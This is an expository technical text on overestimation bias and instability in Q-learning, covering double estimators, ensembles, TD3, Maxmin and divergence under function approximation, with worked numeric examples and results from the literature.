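An uneven bias, unlike a uniform one, can change the greedy policy. If both maxima in the engine example are too high by 0.4, all four Q-values rise by 3.6 and replacing a worn engine remains 0.23 better than keeping it. If only the maximum in the worn state is too high by 0.4, the values settle at 5.55 for replacing a worn engine and 5.60 for keeping it, so the greedy policy keeps the worn engine and loses 2.31 in discounted reward. The policy changes once the excess in the worn state is above 0.37.

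Noise of equal size in all four estimates has a milder effect. In the previous section, one round of updates with Gaussian errors of standard deviation 0.5 cut the average lead of replacing a worn engine over keeping it to about 0.09. If the same noise recurs in every round, the values go on rising, and the value of keeping a good engine settles at about 6.19 instead of 5.34. The lead barely changes after the first round and ends at about 0.10, though noise of 0.5 will often hide a lead that small.

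Uneven bias also affects which data the agent collects. Lee and colleagues note that when some states offer more actions than others, an ε-greedy agent tends to choose the actions with the larger maximisation bias, which makes exploration worse and slows convergence.

### The 1993 failure conditions

Thrun and Schwartz used this build-up to predict when Q-learning would fail. They considered deterministic tasks in which the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. The Q-values should rise with each step along the best path to the goal. If they fall instead, the agent may prefer to move back along the path when it can.

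Suppose that the final step has its correct value of 1 and that every maximum before it is too high by c, where c = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) for n equally good actions with uniform errors of up to ε. Going backwards from the goal, each Q-value is then γ(q + c), where q is the Q-value one step closer. One step back from the goal this gives γ(1 + c), which exceeds 1 if

γ > 1/(1 + c)

From there on, the values keep rising with distance from the goal. The condition is equivalent to the accumulated bias γc/(1 − γ) exceeding 1, the reward for reaching the goal. Uniform bias would be harmless, but here the bias is uneven because the step into the goal ends the episode, so its target contains no maximum and no overestimate. With five actions and errors of up to 0.1, c is 0.067 and the limit on γ is 0.9375.

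This assumes maximal overestimation at every step. Thrun and Schwartz also asked what a single overestimate does if all later values on the path are already correct. On a path of L steps, the correct values of the first two actions are γᴸ and γᴸ⁻¹, and the overestimate γc must not exceed the difference between them. That difference is small if γ is close to 1, because there is little discounting, and also if γ is low, because both values are then tiny. The most favourable choice is γ = (L − 2)/(L − 1), which gives the condition

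c ≤ (L − 2)ᴸ⁻² / (L − 1)ᴸ⁻¹

For a path of 60 steps with five actions, the errors must therefore stay below 0.00943, less than 1% of the reward for reaching the goal. The right-hand side is approximately 1/(2.72 L), so a path twice as long requires errors about half as large. For 1,000 steps the limit is 0.00055.

They tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The robot sensed the distance and direction of both and chose among five movements, with a reward of +1 at the goal and −1 for a collision. The best of six function approximators stored past examples and fitted local polynomials to them. On average over eight runs, it learned the task at moderate discount factors but failed completely at γ = 0.98 and above. By the condition γ > 1/(1 + c), errors of about 0.03 would be enough to cause failure at γ = 0.98.

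A network with linear output units often produced values 10 or more above the correct ones, which could not exceed 1. Thrun and Schwartz attributed this to overestimation. At γ = 0.98, the accumulation formula gives an excess of 10 only if every maximum is about 0.2 too high. The values may therefore also have been diverging, which function approximation can cause by itself.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The conditions describe a worst case with independent errors and a single reward at the end of the episode. They predict failure on average but don't prove that it must occur. DQN later learned many Atari games with γ = 0.99, but most of those games give rewards far more often than once per episode.

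Some of the remedies that Thrun and Schwartz proposed have held up better. They suggested approximators that lean towards low predictions where data are sparse, and targets that contain more observed rewards and rely less on estimates. The accumulation formula shows why the second idea should help. If a target adds up m observed rewards before it takes a maximum, the bias becomes γᵐc/(1 − γᵐ). With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.1, that is 1.9 for m = 5, compared with 9.9 for m = 1. However, the observed rewards depend on the actions the agent took, including exploratory actions, so the target no longer describes the greedy policy alone.

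### Positive errors may last longer than negative ones

The accumulation formula takes the excess of each maximum as given. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, studies how quickly errors already in the table disappear, treating overestimates and underestimates separately. As motivation, Lee runs Sutton and Barto's example ten times from the same initial table and finds that, relative to their starting size, the positive errors shrink more slowly than the negative ones.

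The asymmetry comes from two inequalities. Let e(s, a) be the error Q(s, a) − Q∗(s, a), and let a∗ be an optimal action. Then

e(s, a∗) ≤ maxₐ Q(s, a) − V∗(s) ≤ maxₐ e(s, a)

By the left-hand inequality, the maximum can be too low only if the optimal action is underestimated, and by at most the same amount. Negative errors therefore shrink at least as fast as they would under one fixed optimal policy. The right-hand inequality gives weaker protection against overestimation, because an overestimate of any action in the state, optimal or not, may carry over to the maximum. For positive errors, Lee has to allow for a maximum that switches between actions in the least favourable way, so the guaranteed rate of decay is the same or slower.

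Lee gives an example with one state and two actions, both of which earn nothing and lead back to the same state, so all true values are 0. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent updates one action 90% of the time and the other only 10%. Suppose that the estimate for the rarely updated action starts at +1 and the estimate for the frequently updated one at −20, with α = 0.05. The maximum is always the rarely updated action's estimate, so the target for both actions is 0.9 times that overestimate. Counting updates to either action, the overestimate shrinks on average by only 0.05% per update and takes about 1,390 updates to halve. The other estimate rises from −20 to 0 in about 70 updates, then continues towards the same positive target and becomes too high as well.

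The example depends on which action is overestimated. If it is the frequently updated one, the error shrinks nine times as fast, but the guarantee for positive errors stays the same because it has to cover the worst case. Lee states the result's main limitation, which is that it compares two upper bounds, so positive errors need not last longer in any particular problem or run. The analysis also does not show that errors are positive on average. With a constant step size, the bounds guarantee nothing below a certain level of noise.

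### The cost in samples

If overestimation slows learning, Q-learning should need more data than a method without a maximum. The natural comparison is temporal-difference (TD) learning, which uses the same kind of update to estimate the value of one fixed policy. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021) analysed the tabular versions of both methods in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, with rewards between 0 and 1. They assumed a simulator that samples one next state for every state-action pair in each round, so exploration plays no part.

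With H = 1/(1 − γ) for the effective horizon, the numbers of samples that make every estimate accurate to within ε are as follows, apart from constants and logarithmic factors:

| Method | Samples |
|---|---|
| TD learning, one fixed policy | (number of states) × H³/ε² |
| Q-learning | (number of state-action pairs) × H⁴/ε² |
| Best possible method for finding Q∗ | (number of state-action pairs) × H³/ε² |

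Q-learning needs more rounds by a factor of H, which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Other methods find Q∗ with H³, so having to choose between actions does not make the problem itself that much harder. One such method estimates the transition probabilities from the data and then solves the estimated problem. Li and colleagues constructed a problem with four states and two actions in which Q-learning needs about H⁴/ε² rounds, so a better proof could not remove the extra factor. Their result holds for constant step sizes and for step sizes of the form 1/(1 + k(1 − γ)n), with k a positive constant.

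A rough calculation gives the same powers of H. If a state earns 1 per step and moves to a state worth nothing with probability about 1/H, its value is of order H, so the value of a sampled next state has a variance of about H² × 1/H = H. For the starting error to decay within T rounds, the step size α must be about H/T.

- With one action, each round adds a variance of α²H and removes a fraction of about α/H of the squared error. The two balance at αH², which is H³/T. Setting this equal to ε² gives T = H³/ε².
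- With two equally good actions, the difference between their estimates has a variance of about αH, so each maximum is too high by about √(αH). Accumulation multiplies this by H. The squared bias is then αH³, or H⁴/T, which gives T = H⁴/ε².

On this account, the additional factor is the accumulated overestimation bias. Chen and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the 2021 paper, likewise interpret the result as a measure of how much overestimation slows Q-learning. They also extend the upper bound to all levels of accuracy ε, where the original proof covered only ε up to 1. The lower bound concerns only the mean squared error in one specially constructed problem, so it does not mean that Q-learning is slower by a factor of H on every problem.

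Q-learning can avoid the extra factor without estimating the transition probabilities. Li and colleagues cite a version that reduces the variance of its targets and needs only H³ for ε below 1. They also consider double Q-learning, the best-known remedy for overestimation, but in 2021 it was unclear whether it could provably do better than ordinary Q-learning.

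## Double estimators and ensembles

Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010) uses one table to choose the maximizing action and another to estimate its value. Later methods take minimums or averages over several value functions. All of these methods keep the maximum over actions and change the estimates that go into it.

### One table chooses, the other values

Call the tables Q₁ and Q₂. The agent can use both to act, for example by being ε-greedy on their average. After each transition it picks one table at random to update. If it picks Q₁, the update is

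a∗ = argmaxₐ′ Q₁(s′, a′)

Q₁(s, a) ← Q₁(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q₂(s′, a∗) − Q₁(s, a) ]

If it picks Q₂, the two tables swap roles. Suppose a good engine has just earned 1 and worn out. For the worn state, Q₁ is 2.5 for keeping and 2.0 for replacing, while Q₂ is 2.1 and 2.4. Q-learning with the first table alone would use a target of 3.25, as before. In Double Q-learning, Q₁ still selects keeping, but the value of keeping comes from Q₂, so the target is 1 + 0.9 × 2.1 = 2.89.

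The earlier example with errors of ±0.5 shows how the double estimator changes the bias. In that example, replacing the worn engine was truly worth 4.31 and keeping it 4.08, and the largest estimate averaged 4.50. Replacing has the larger estimate in three of the four equally likely cases. If the errors in the second table are independent of those in the first, its estimate for the chosen action is right on average, whichever action that is. The double estimate therefore averages 0.75 × 4.31 + 0.25 × 4.08 = 4.25, which is 0.06 too low instead of 0.19 too high.

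In general, with q(a) for the true values,

E[Q₂(s′, a∗)] = Σₐ P(a∗ = a) q(a) ≤ maxₐ q(a)

An average of true values cannot exceed the largest of them, and it is lower whenever the first table has some chance of selecting an inferior action. If all actions are equally good, the double estimator has no bias, while the ordinary maximum overestimates the most.

For two actions with Gaussian errors and a gap of Δ, the bias of the double estimator is −Δ Φ(−Δ/s), where s = σ√2 as before. This is the second term of the formula for the ordinary maximum, without the positive first term.

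| Gap between the actions | Bias of the maximum | Bias of the double estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.56σ | 0 |
| 1σ | +0.20σ | −0.24σ |
| 2σ | +0.05σ | −0.16σ |

The double estimator never underestimates by more than 0.24σ, but it is more biased than the single estimator once the gap is above about 0.87σ. The comparison also favors the double estimator because it uses the same σ for both, whereas two tables that split the same data each have a σ about 1.4 times as large.

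Van Hasselt proved that both tables converge to Q∗ under much the same conditions as Q-learning, if each receives infinitely many updates. The target for Q₁ differs from a Q-learning target only by γ[Q₂(s′, a∗) − Q₁(s′, a∗)], and the updates shrink the difference between the tables to zero.

### Roulette

Van Hasselt's best-known experiment simulates a roulette player who stakes $1 at a time. The player chooses between 170 bets and walking away, which is worth $0. Nearly every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, and every bet returns the player to the same state. The discount factor is 0.95, and each trial updates all 171 actions once.

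After 100,000 trials, Q-learning with step sizes of 1/n valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. With step sizes of 1/n^0.8, the values were between $9.58 and $9.64. Double Q-learning converged much faster and did not underestimate significantly.

The bets have almost identical values because their targets all contain the same inflated maximum. Walking away ends the game, so its target contains no maximum and its value stays at $0. A greedy player would therefore never leave. Step sizes of 1/n also make early overestimates fade slowly. At γ = 0.95, more than half of an initial error survives 100,000 rounds, compared with about a tenth when the step sizes are 1/n^0.8.

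Roulette is a favourable case for Double Q-learning, since a wrong choice costs only a few cents. Van Hasselt also tested it on a small grid world with the same random rewards that Wagenbach and Sabatelli later used. Double Q-learning found a better policy than Q-learning and earned much more reward per step, but after 10,000 steps its estimate of the starting state's value was not much closer than Q-learning's to the correct 0.36.

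### Double DQN on 49 Atari games

Double DQN uses DQN's current network, with weights θ, to choose the action and its target network, with weights θ⁻, to value it:

r + γ Q(s′, argmaxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ); θ⁻)

This needs no additional network. But the errors of the two networks are far from independent, and immediately after each copy the target is the same as in Q-learning.

Van Hasselt and colleagues used this method for the first large measurement of overestimation. They trained on 49 Atari games for 200 million frames per game, and used six random seeds for the value comparisons. During training, they regularly averaged the largest Q-value over 125,000 steps of play. Afterwards, they ran the best policy and calculated the discounted rewards it collected from the states it visited. Without bias, the two figures should match at the end of training.

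DQN's estimates were too high in all 49 games, by varying amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor they grew so large that the plots needed a logarithmic scale, and scores fell when the overestimation began. Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the realised returns, and its learning in these two games was far more stable. Van Hasselt and colleagues concluded that overestimation, rather than the general instability of off-policy learning with function approximation, had caused the drop in scores. Since only the target had changed, overestimation probably played a part. But changing the target also changes how value estimates feed back into their own updates, so the experiment does not fully separate the two explanations.

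The next table gives median scores over the 49 games, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%.

| Test | DQN | Double DQN | Double DQN, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes, after a short random wait | 93.5% | 114.7% | – |
| Up to 30 minutes, from positions in a human expert's games | 47.5% | 88.4% | 116.7% |

The untuned version used settings chosen for DQN. The tuned version explored less and updated the target network a third as often, which keeps the two networks different for longer.

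The gains were uneven. The score on Road Runner rose from 233% to 617% in the five-minute test, but the score on Centipede fell from 63% to 21%, and Double DQN scored below DQN in 18 of the 49 games. In Pong, DQN played optimally even though it slightly overestimated action values.

### Training two value functions

Nagarajan and colleagues repeated the measurement on 57 games, with five seeds per game. Double DQN still overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored nothing. Their own method, Deep Double Q-learning or DDQL, is closer to the tabular original because it trains both value functions. The target for the first is

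r + γ Q(s′, argmaxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ₁⁻); θ₂⁻)

and the target for the second has the indices swapped. The two value functions share all hidden layers of one network but have separate output layers, and they train on different batches from the same replay buffer.

DDQL also overestimated, but less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games, and it outperformed Double DQN in 47. Its interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all scores, was 31% higher. DDQL makes half as many updates, so Nagarajan and colleagues checked whether this explained the improvement. Double DQN did not benefit from the lower update rate. When they doubled DDQL's rate, it still overestimated less than Double DQN but played worse than before.

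They then made the two value functions more independent, which should bring them closer to the theory:

| Layers that the two value functions share | Overestimation | Interquartile mean relative to Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden layers (DDQL) | Highest of the three | +31% |
| Only the convolutional layers | Intermediate, often below zero | +32% |
| None | Lowest, often below zero | +23% |

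Fully separate networks thus reduced overestimation the most and had the smallest gain in score. On a subset of 11 games, Nagarajan and colleagues also gave each value function its own replay buffer, so that no transition trained both. This brought DDQL's overestimation closer to zero but slightly lowered its scores. When the networks were also separate, overestimation fell further and performance became much worse. They suggest that training on separate data requires the value functions to generalise better, and that shared layers help them do so.

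Which design scores higher also depends on the game. In Demon Attack, separate networks scored about 99,000 and shared layers about 10,000, but in Venture, separate networks scored 0 and shared layers 1,160. Overestimation therefore predicts performance poorly when the change that reduces it also affects how the network learns.

### Minimums and averages

A robot that can apply any torque to its joints has infinitely many actions, so it cannot compare them all. Actor-critic methods train one network, the actor, to output an action that has a high value according to another network, the critic. The actor takes over the role of the argmax. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, showed that this also leads to overestimation. Double DQN's remedy helped little, because the actor changes slowly and the current and target networks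 remain too similar. Two separately trained pairs of actors and critics did better but still overestimated. Their algorithm, TD3, instead uses the smaller of two critics' values:

r + γ min( Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′) )

Here a′ is the action of an actor trained on the first critic, and both values come from target networks. Training the actor favours actions that the first critic overvalues, so that critic's estimate is a rough upper limit. The second critic can lower the target but not raise it. Unlike in Double Q-learning, both critics learn from the same target and the same data. Soft actor-critic uses the same minimum and also rewards randomness in the policy.

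For any fixed action, the smaller of two independent Gaussian estimates is 0.56σ too low on average. Fujimoto and colleagues accepted this bias because the actor avoids actions with low values, so underestimates should spread less than overestimates. They also expected the minimum to make policy updates safer, because it favours states whose values the critics estimate with little variance.

Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, extended the idea to N value functions and ordinary discrete actions:

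r + γ maxₐ′ minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, a′)

With N = 1 this is Q-learning, and the bias falls as N grows. For n equally good actions and independent uniform errors of up to ε, they derived

bias = γε(1 − 2t), where t is the product of k/(k + 1/N) for k = 1, …, n

With ten actions, the expression in brackets is 0.82 for one table, 0.46 for two, 0.19 for three and almost exactly 0 for four. These values assume that all ten actions are equally good. If one action is far better than the rest, only its own estimates matter, and the expression is −0.6 for four tables. States differ in how many good actions they have, so no single N removes the bias everywhere.

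The tables must also share the data, so each one has larger errors. Under the same assumptions, the minimum has a lower variance than a single table trained on all the data only if N is at least 8. With four tables, the variance is 28% higher. On seven small benchmark games, a deep version of Maxmin did as well as or better than the alternatives, with N chosen separately for each game.

Averaging reduces the noise without deliberately lowering the values. *Averaged-DQN* (2016) takes the mean of the last K learned networks before it applies the maximum:

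r + γ maxₐ′ (1/K) Σₖ Q(s′, a′; θₖ)

Averaging K successive networks takes K times as many forward passes but no additional training updates. If the errors were independent, both the noise and the bias would fall by a factor of √K. For ten equally good actions and K = 10, the bias would drop from 1.54σ to 0.49σ. Successive networks resemble each other, so the real reduction is presumably smaller. Lan and colleagues point out that averaging over a finite number of value functions never removes the overestimation completely.

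Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, combine the ordinary maximum with the double estimator for large action sets. Their method uses the first table to select the K best actions, then takes the second table's maximum among them. K = 1 gives Double Q-learning, and including all actions gives the ordinary upward bias. They tested it on a problem with one state and 80 actions, all with random rewards of mean 0 and standard deviation 10, so the correct value was 0. Q-learning estimated 39.6, Double Q-learning −53.5, Maxmin with two tables 12.2, and the new method −0.6 with K = 6.

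Much of double Q-learning's large error probably comes from how the agent chose actions. It mostly tried actions that already looked good, so an action with unlucky early rewards could keep its low estimate for a long time. The double estimator has no bias when all actions are equally good, but that result assumes that each estimate is right on average, which this way of choosing actions can violate.

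Li and colleagues argue that some K always removes the bias, but K must be a whole number, so in practice some bias may remain. With 40 actions, the estimate jumped from −2.4 at K = 4 to 3.9 at K = 5. The method beat eight alternatives on six games, by 53% in Asterix. However, these games have few actions, so Li and colleagues enlarged the action sets 20 to 40 times. They also reported the best K for each game. The evidence for problems with naturally large action sets is therefore limited.

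### Underestimates that sustain themselves

Underestimates can still do harm, even if they spread less than overestimates, as Fujimoto and colleagues argue. Lan and colleagues varied the mean reward of the noisy actions that follow a move to the left in Sutton and Barto's example. With a mean of −0.1, as in the original, Double Q-learning was the fastest to learn not to move left. With a mean of +0.1, Q-learning was fastest, and Double Q-learning settled on the wrong policy.

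Contraction theory gives another reason for concern about double Q-learning. Lan and colleagues proved that tabular learning converges for any target rule that is a non-expansion and equals the ordinary maximum when all tables agree. Maxmin and averaging meet both conditions. Double Q-learning's target is not a non-expansion, because a tiny change in the first table can switch a∗ and so change the target by the whole difference between two entries in the second. Van Hasselt's convergence proof still works because the two tables eventually agree, but they need not agree if approximation errors never fade.

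Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, studied this case. They added fresh random errors to both value functions in every round and looked for values that stay the same on average. In their example, the agent can stay in state s₀ for a reward of 1.1 per step, or earn 1 by moving to s₁, where it then earns 1 per step forever. With γ = 0.99, staying is worth 110 and leaving is worth 100. With independent uniform errors of up to 1, Double Q-learning has three fixed points:

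| Value of s₀ | Probability of choosing to stay |
|---|---|
| 100.162 | 62.2% |
| 101.159 | 92.9% |
| 110 | 100% |

At the lowest fixed point, staying appears to be worth 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.162 = 100.26, only 0.26 more than leaving. Errors of up to 1 often outweigh this difference, so the first value function selects staying only 62.2% of the time. The second value function values these choices correctly, which gives 0.622 × 100.26 + 0.378 × 100 = 100.162, the same estimate as before. This is the true value of a policy that often leaves, and the policy often leaves because the estimate is low. On average, values that start above the middle fixed point move to 110, and those that start below it move to 100.162.

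Ren and colleagues showed, in a slightly modified example, that taking the minimum of two critics can also produce extra fixed points. They left the question open for ordinary Q-learning, but in their model it has exactly one fixed point, by the contraction argument. Adding the same errors to two sets of values does not change the distance between them, so the average of the noisy maximum is still a non-expansion, and multiplying by γ makes it a contraction. The same argument applies to Maxmin.

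A unique fixed point can still be a poor one. If s₁ has two equally good actions, as in the example, each maximum there is 0.33 too high on average, and this error accumulates until s₁ appears to be worth 133.3. The value of s₀ settles at about 133.5, and staying leads by only 0.22. With errors of up to 1, the agent would choose to stay about 60% of the time, slightly less often than at the worst fixed point of Double Q-learning, which also has a correct solution that it can reach.

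It may take a long time to get there. In 1,000 simulated runs with Gaussian errors, nearly a third had still not found the optimal solution after 200,000 iterations. Ren and colleagues proposed a partial fix, which places a floor under the target:

max( bootstrapped target, r + γ V_DP(s′) )

V_DP comes from dynamic programming on a simplified table of the environment. The table is built from stored transitions by merging states that look the same at low resolution. In the two-state example, a floor of 100.5 for s₀ was enough to free the agent. On Atari games, the method with the floor learned faster than Double DQN and reached higher final scores. The table's values alone did not beat deep Q-learning.

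The fix is not guaranteed to reduce bias in general. If merging states makes V_DP too high, the outer maximum preserves the error and overestimation returns. Ren and colleagues therefore calculated V_DP conservatively, ignoring actions the agent had never tried. Even a correct floor introduces some upward bias, because it cuts off negative errors but not positive ones.

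## Why value learning can oscillate or diverge

A biased method settles on the wrong values, while an unstable method's values cycle or grow without limit. When values are stored in a table, the contraction argument rules out instability in value iteration. That argument no longer suffices with function approximation, because each update has two steps. The Bellman operator produces targets, and the approximator then fits them as closely as it can. Only the first step is guaranteed to shrink the largest error.

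### How a fit can undo the contraction

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published a two-state example of this in a 1996 article on feature-based methods. Each state has one action, which leads to the second state and gives no reward. The approximator has a single parameter w and gives the first state the value w and the second the value 2w. Both true values are 0, so w = 0 represents them exactly.

Suppose that w starts anywhere else. Both states lead to the second, so both targets are 2γw. A least-squares fit with equal weight on the two states picks the new parameter w′ that minimises

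(w′ − 2γw)² + (2w′ − 2γw)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5w′ = 6γw. Each refit therefore multiplies w by 6γ/5, and w grows without limit if γ > 5/6. At γ = 0.9 the factor is 1.08, and w doubles about every nine refits.

For positive w, the largest error before the update is 2w. The Bellman operator shrinks it to 2γw, as expected from the contraction proof. The fit then sets the second state's value to 0.4 times the first target plus 0.8 times the second. The weights sum to 1.2, so the fitted value overshoots two equal targets by 20%. The full update therefore multiplies the largest error by 1.2γ.

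The example has only one action per state, so it contains no maximum. It also has no noise, so overestimation does not contribute. Removing the maximum from Q-learning would therefore not remove this cause of divergence.

What matters instead is how much weight the fit gives each state. If the first state has a share d of the weight, a refit multiplies w by

2γ(2 − d) / (4 − 3d)

An agent that follows the transitions soon reaches the second state and stays there, so in the long run d is 0, the factor is γ, and w converges to 0. In *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved that TD learning with a linear approximator converges when it samples states as often as the policy visits them. With other sampling frequencies it may diverge. In the example with γ = 0.99, a 4% share for the first state is enough to cause divergence.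 Kang gives it 99%, and the updates then move w away from the correct solution at any step size.

The 1997 result does not apply to Q-learning, because Q-learning's data generally come from a different policy than the greedy one in its targets. Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the "deadly triad".

A target network does not solve the problem. If DQN trained to convergence between copies, each copy would complete one refit of the kind above. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt et al., 2018) found that in the two-state example a target network only slows the divergence. A more flexible approximator did help. With a second learnable parameter u, and the values set to w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), the values at first seemed to diverge but then returned to 0.

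Complete refits can be less stable than small steps. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lee and Lim, 2026) gives an example using the same two states with features 1 and −10, γ = 0.9 and 99% of the weight on the first state. Each refit multiplies the parameter by about −4, whereas one averaged update with a step size of 0.1 reaches the correct value. The paper also gives an example of the reverse, with one state whose feature is 10. Refits converge there, but each averaged update with a step size of 0.5 multiplies the parameter by −4. This second failure is less worrying because any step size below 0.2 prevents it.

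### Approximators that cannot stretch errors

An approximator avoids the overshoot in the two-state example if every fitted value is a weighted average of the targets, with fixed nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Two sets of fitted values then cannot differ by more than the two sets of targets do, so the fit is a non-expansion, and the Bellman operator followed by the fit is still a contraction with factor γ. Gordon (1995), in *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming*, proved convergence for a class of such "averagers", which includes k-nearest-neighbour methods. State aggregation, which sorts states into groups and stores one value per group, is another averager. In the two-state example it would give both states the same value and multiply it by γ in each round.

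The drawback is that the aggregated values can be inaccurate. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that if the optimal values within each group differ by at most e, the error of the aggregated values is at most e/(1 − γ), and they constructed a case that attains this bound. So at γ = 0.99, a difference of 1 within a group can become an error of 100. The bound on the loss from acting greedily grows even faster, as 1/(1 − γ)². Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called this a severe weakness, though they thought errors of that size may be rare in practice.

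Wiering (2004), in *Convergence and Divergence in Standard and Averaging Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example without bootstrapping. A one-parameter approximator has to fit a target of 1 where its feature is 0.5 and a target of 2 where its feature is 1. A parameter of 2 fits both exactly, but Wiering's averaging rule, which moves the parameter directly towards each target in proportion to the feature, arrives at (0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2)/1.5 = 5/3. In experiments on a 51-by-51 maze, averaging gave better results than the standard fit at small discount factors. At large discount factors the standard fit did better, although it did not always converge.

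Neural networks are not averagers. They extrapolate, so a fitted value can lie outside the range of all the targets.

### What the maximum adds

Taking the maximum cannot increase the largest error, but its slope jumps where two actions have equal estimated values. The target depends only on the larger estimate, so when the greedy action switches, the target barely changes but follows a different estimate from then on. This switch can easily happen for a worn engine.

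Changes in the greedy policy during learning do no lasting harm when the values are stored in a table. With a linear approximator they can, because each greedy policy has its own update rule. For one fixed policy, the average update multiplies the error by the same matrix every time. Lee and Lim show that the maximum makes the system switch between matrices. Switching can be unstable even if each rule is stable by itself. For example, suppose one rule replaces the pair (x, y) with (2y, 0) and another replaces it with (0, 2x). Applying either rule twice in a row gives (0, 0), but alternating them from (1, 1) gives (2, 0), (0, 4), (8, 0) and so on.

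Lee and Lim prove that averaged linear Q-learning converges to a unique solution if the errors shrink under every possible order of switching. This condition is stricter than necessary because the estimates determine when Q-learning switches, and they may not produce the worst order.

When the condition fails, there may be no solution to converge to. In this example the data are fixed, so only the maximizing action can switch. State x has one action, which gives a reward of 1 and leads to state y. State y has two actions, each of which ends the episode with no reward. The approximator gives x the value θ and the two actions in y the values 2θ and −2θ. The discount factor is 0.9, and 98% of the updates are for x, with 1% for each action in y.

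- If the target always used the action valued at −2θ, the updates would converge to θ = 0.35. But at that θ the other action has the larger estimate.
- If the target always used the action valued at 2θ, the only solution would be θ = −1.39, where again the other action has the larger estimate.

Neither solution is consistent with the maximum. When the target uses the maximum, the average update is positive at every θ, so θ increases forever.

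### When the greedy policy also chooses the data

An agent that acts greedily, or nearly so, changes the data it learns from whenever its greedy action switches. This can keep the values moving even with an averager. In *Stable Fitted Reinforcement Learning*, Gordon describes an agent that tries to minimise cost and makes only one choice, between an upper and a lower path. The final step costs 1 on average on the upper path and 2 on the lower one. But the approximator stores a single estimate for both final steps, so the paths look equally good apart from noise.

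90% of the time, the agent takes the path that currently looks better. The shared estimate moves towards 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 while that is the upper path, and towards 1.9 while it is the lower one. Noise keeps changing which path looks better, so the estimate oscillates forever, which is called chattering. Gordon notes that shrinking the step size to zero would not have prevented this. A fixed exploration policy would have, because the weights of the two final steps would then stay constant.

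In Gordon's example, the two paths look the same. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, constructed an example where each path looks better when the agent is taking the other. From state A, going left leads through B and D, and going right through C and E. Without discounting, the true values are 0 for B, 1 for D, 2 for C and 3 for E, so going right is better by 2. The approximator stores one value for B and E and another for C and D. In each round, it fits the values of the states that the current policy visits, and the agent then switches to the greedy policy.

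| Current policy | Fitted value of B and E | Fitted value of C and D | Greedy choice at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 1 | Right |
| Right | 3 | 2 | Left |

The fit is exact for every state the policy visits after A, but the greedy choice also depends on a state the policy never visits, whose value comes entirely from generalisation. The cycle never ends, and no set of values stays the same from one round to the next.

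De Farias and Van Roy (2000), in *Approximate value iteration with randomized policies*, showed that approximate value iteration need not have a fixed point, but that a class of randomised policies guarantees at least one. The crucial property of these policies is that action probabilities change continuously with the values, whereas under a greedy policy they can jump. Continuity matters because, by Brouwer's theorem, any continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself has a fixed point.

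Young and Sutton's example shows how much this helps. Let ρ be the probability of going right. The fitted values are then 3ρ for B and E and 1 + ρ for C and D, so going right appears better by 1 − 2ρ. A softmax policy picks actions with probabilities proportional to exp(value/λ), where the temperature λ sets how random the choices are. At any temperature, ρ = 1/2 is a fixed point, because both actions then appear to be worth 1.5 and the agent picks each with equal probability. It earns 1 on average, compared with 2 for always going right.

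The updates may not reach a fixed point even when one exists. If the agent refits completely in each round, the policy still cycles at temperatures below 0.5. Partial updates help. At λ = 0.1, for example, the values settle near the fixed point if each round corrects less than a third of the error.

A soft policy can also settle on behavior that is worse than choosing at random. Young and Sutton rearranged the rewards so that going left always appears better by exactly 1, although going right is still actually better by 2. A greedy agent always goes left, and a softmax agent with λ = 1 goes right only 27% of the time.

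*On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) tests a softmax policy, mixed with some uniform exploration, on another of Gordon's chattering examples. SARSA still chattered at a temperature of 0.01, but dividing the rewards by ten stopped the chattering. For a softmax policy, dividing all values by ten has the same effect as multiplying the temperature by ten, so this result also suggests that the sharpness of the policy causes the chattering.

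Gordon proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* that SARSA's weights may chatter but stay bounded if the policy changes only between episodes. Under each policy, the weights move towards that policy's fixed point, and there are only finitely many such points. The region that contains the weights may be large, and Gordon concedes that the bound gives little reason to expect useful values.

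Q-learning with a linear approximator has no such guarantee in general, but a suitable exploration policy can provide one. According to *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²* (2025), Meyn proved in 2024 that the weights stay bounded if the agent explores with a softmax policy whose temperature adapts to them. That paper adds a rate of convergence to a bounded set, without a target network or any other change to the update. The adaptive temperature interrupts a feedback loop described in *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). As the weights grow, so do the differences between the Q-values, which makes an ordinary softmax policy greedier. The greedier policy exploits approximation errors, and this makes the weights grow further.

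It is less clear whether such cycles matter in deep networks. A deep network's greedy policy changes rapidly during training, but *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) considers this kind of oscillation an unlikely explanation. The networks in its experiments should have been able to represent any value function reasonably well, whereas the examples above depend on states that must share a value.

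### How often deep networks diverge

DQN combines all three parts of the deadly triad, yet it learned to play many Atari games. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to replay and target networks, which made learning stable enough in practice but did not remove the instability.

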